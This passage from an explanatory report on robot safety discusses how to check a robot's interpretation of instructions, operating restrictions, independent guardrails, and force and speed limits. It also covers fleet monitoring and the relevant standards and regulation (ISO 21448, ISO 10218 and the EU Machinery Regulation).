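One response is to check the robot's interpretation each time it receives an instruction. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes robots that translate ordinary language into explicit conditions and steps. For "bring the red book on the table to the sofa", the robot must identify the book, pick it up, carry it to the sofa and put it down. A person can inspect this interpretation, and a planner can check further requirements, such as staying out of part of the room.

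Engineers then don't need to list every possible task before the robot enters service, but the check still relies on the robot's picture of the room. If the robot has mistaken a red box for the book, it can produce a valid plan for moving the wrong object. The robot can also make its picture outdated by moving an object. Quartey therefore claims only that people can assess the robot's behaviour "under the assumptions of their models".

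### Limiting the harm from a missed situation

Engineers can make unfamiliar situations less common by restricting a robot's operating conditions. A delivery robot that uses one staff corridor in daytime will meet fewer of them than one that travels throughout a hospital. Participants in the UK workshop wanted evidence that developers had defined a robot's operating conditions completely, and testing in restricted settings before wider use. But a written restriction doesn't keep other people out. The workshop's railway group pointed out that an inspection robot may meet trespassers. A robot also has to recognise when it has left its permitted conditions, which is harder when fog thickens gradually than when the boundary is a locked door.

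Another option is to put simple limits around complex behaviour. Kim and colleagues propose guardrails that are separate from the robot's main AI model. One part monitors risk, another screens plans before the robot carries them out, and a third can change or block movements that break physical limits. The physical limits can't identify a dangerous object, and the plan screening may depend on an AI model that misreads the situation. Kim and colleagues argue for using several kinds of protection together, but they report no experiment on the complete design.

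Physical limits on a robot work whatever the reason for its movement, so engineers can benefit from them without predicting why it might strike someone. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the German Aerospace Center in which a robot struck soft tissue with tools such as a screwdriver and a knife. Without collision detection, the tools caused deep cuts and punctures. With limits on force and speed, the researchers observed no injuries.

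The limit still has to suit the people and the task. Hamrikova and colleagues also describe a robot that broke a seven-year-old's finger at a chess tournament in Moscow, although it reportedly had a force-limiting mode. The robot had a rigid gripper and no sensors to detect people, and its designers had not allowed for a child's unpredictable behaviour.

The workshop participants also wanted tests to show that the safety system is independent of the AI. This is easier to do for a fixed speed limit than for a second AI model that processes the same image.

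Some situations will appear only after release, and a large fleet will encounter them sooner. If a situation arises once in 10,000 operating hours, a single robot working eight hours a day will take almost three and a half years to encounter it, on average. A fleet of 100 will take less than two weeks. Manufacturers can learn much faster if they collect reports from all their customers, revise the analysis and update every robot. But somebody has to notice the misreading, and the first encounter may injure a person, so monitoring can't replace limits in place from the start.

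### What standards and regulation require

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals directly with hazards that arise without a fault. It covers incomplete specifications, limits of performance and foreseeable misuse. Neurohr and colleagues argue that its approach is also relevant to other automated systems. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

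| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Developers can show that the system copes | The system would cope, but nobody has checked |
| **Hazardous** | Developers change the design or restrict its use | Developers search through analysis and varied testing |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups acceptably small. When testing reveals an unknown hazardous scenario, developers can change the system to handle it. They can't count the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain, but they can estimate how often these occur. If 3,000 hours of varied testing reveal no new hazardous scenario, the rule of three gives an upper limit on their rate of about one per 1,000 hours, with 95 percent confidence. This holds only if the test conditions match those in service and the testers recognise a hazardous scenario when it occurs.

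The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Hamrikova and colleagues quote its second part, which covers robot applications and cells: "it is not possible to provide an exhaustive list of all significant hazards". Companies therefore have to assess each application. The revision drops the term "collaborative robot" and allows only verified and validated applications to count as collaborative, because an arm that is safe when handling boxes of tissues may be dangerous when handling hot metal bolts.

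The standard describes three ways for people and robots to share a space: guiding the robot by hand, monitoring its speed and distance from people, and limiting its power and force. According to Hamrikova and colleagues, FMEA is the only analysis technique the standard names for verification and validation. Companies worried about misreadings therefore have to decide for themselves whether to add a method such as STPA or HAZOP.

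The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a machine is designed to change its behaviour after sale, the assessment must also cover any hazards from those changes that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. What counts as foreseeable depends partly on what other people already know, so a manufacturer would find it hard to call a misreading unforeseeable if its own operators had been reporting it for months.
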